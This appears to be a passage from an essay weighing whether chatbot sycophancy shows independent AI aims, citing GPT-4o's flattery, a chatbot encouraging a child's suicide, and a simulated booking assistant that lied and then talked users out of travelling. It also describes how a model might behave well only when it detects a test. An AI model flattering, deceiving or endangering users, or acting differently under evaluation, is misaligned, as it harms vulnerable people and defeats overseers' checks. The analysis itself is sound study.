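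They nevertheless see evidence of "weird, alien drives". But flattery is a familiar human vice, and we would expect it from a model rewarded for approval. Even the stranger replies, in which ChatGPT told a mechanic he had brought it to life, resemble the fiction and mystical writing that models learn from. GPT-4o did have a drive if the word means only a stable tendency to produce such replies, but this adds nothing to the modest conclusions.

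Evidence of an independent aim might include a model that keeps users talking even where its training penalised this, finds new ways to do so when its developer blocks the old ones, and behaves well only when it detects a test. The simulated booking assistant that stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling comes closest, but its reward for approval still favoured both tactics.

Miller asks what hope there is of controlling a more advanced AI if companies can't yet stop a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide. LaCroix argues that alignment becomes harder as a model takes on more kinds of tasks for more kinds of people. AlphaFold has one well-defined job, predicting the structure of proteins, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT first for homework help and later as a confidant. However, at least one fault became less common as OpenAI's models grew more capable, since GPT-5.4 endorsed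 far fewer delusions than GPT-4o.

The comparison with advanced AI is strongest when it concerns how companies behave. OpenAI released a model with a fault it had not tested for, learned of the fault from users and then repaired it. The same sequence would be far more dangerous with a system whose first serious failure could not be reversed, even if that system had no aims of its own.
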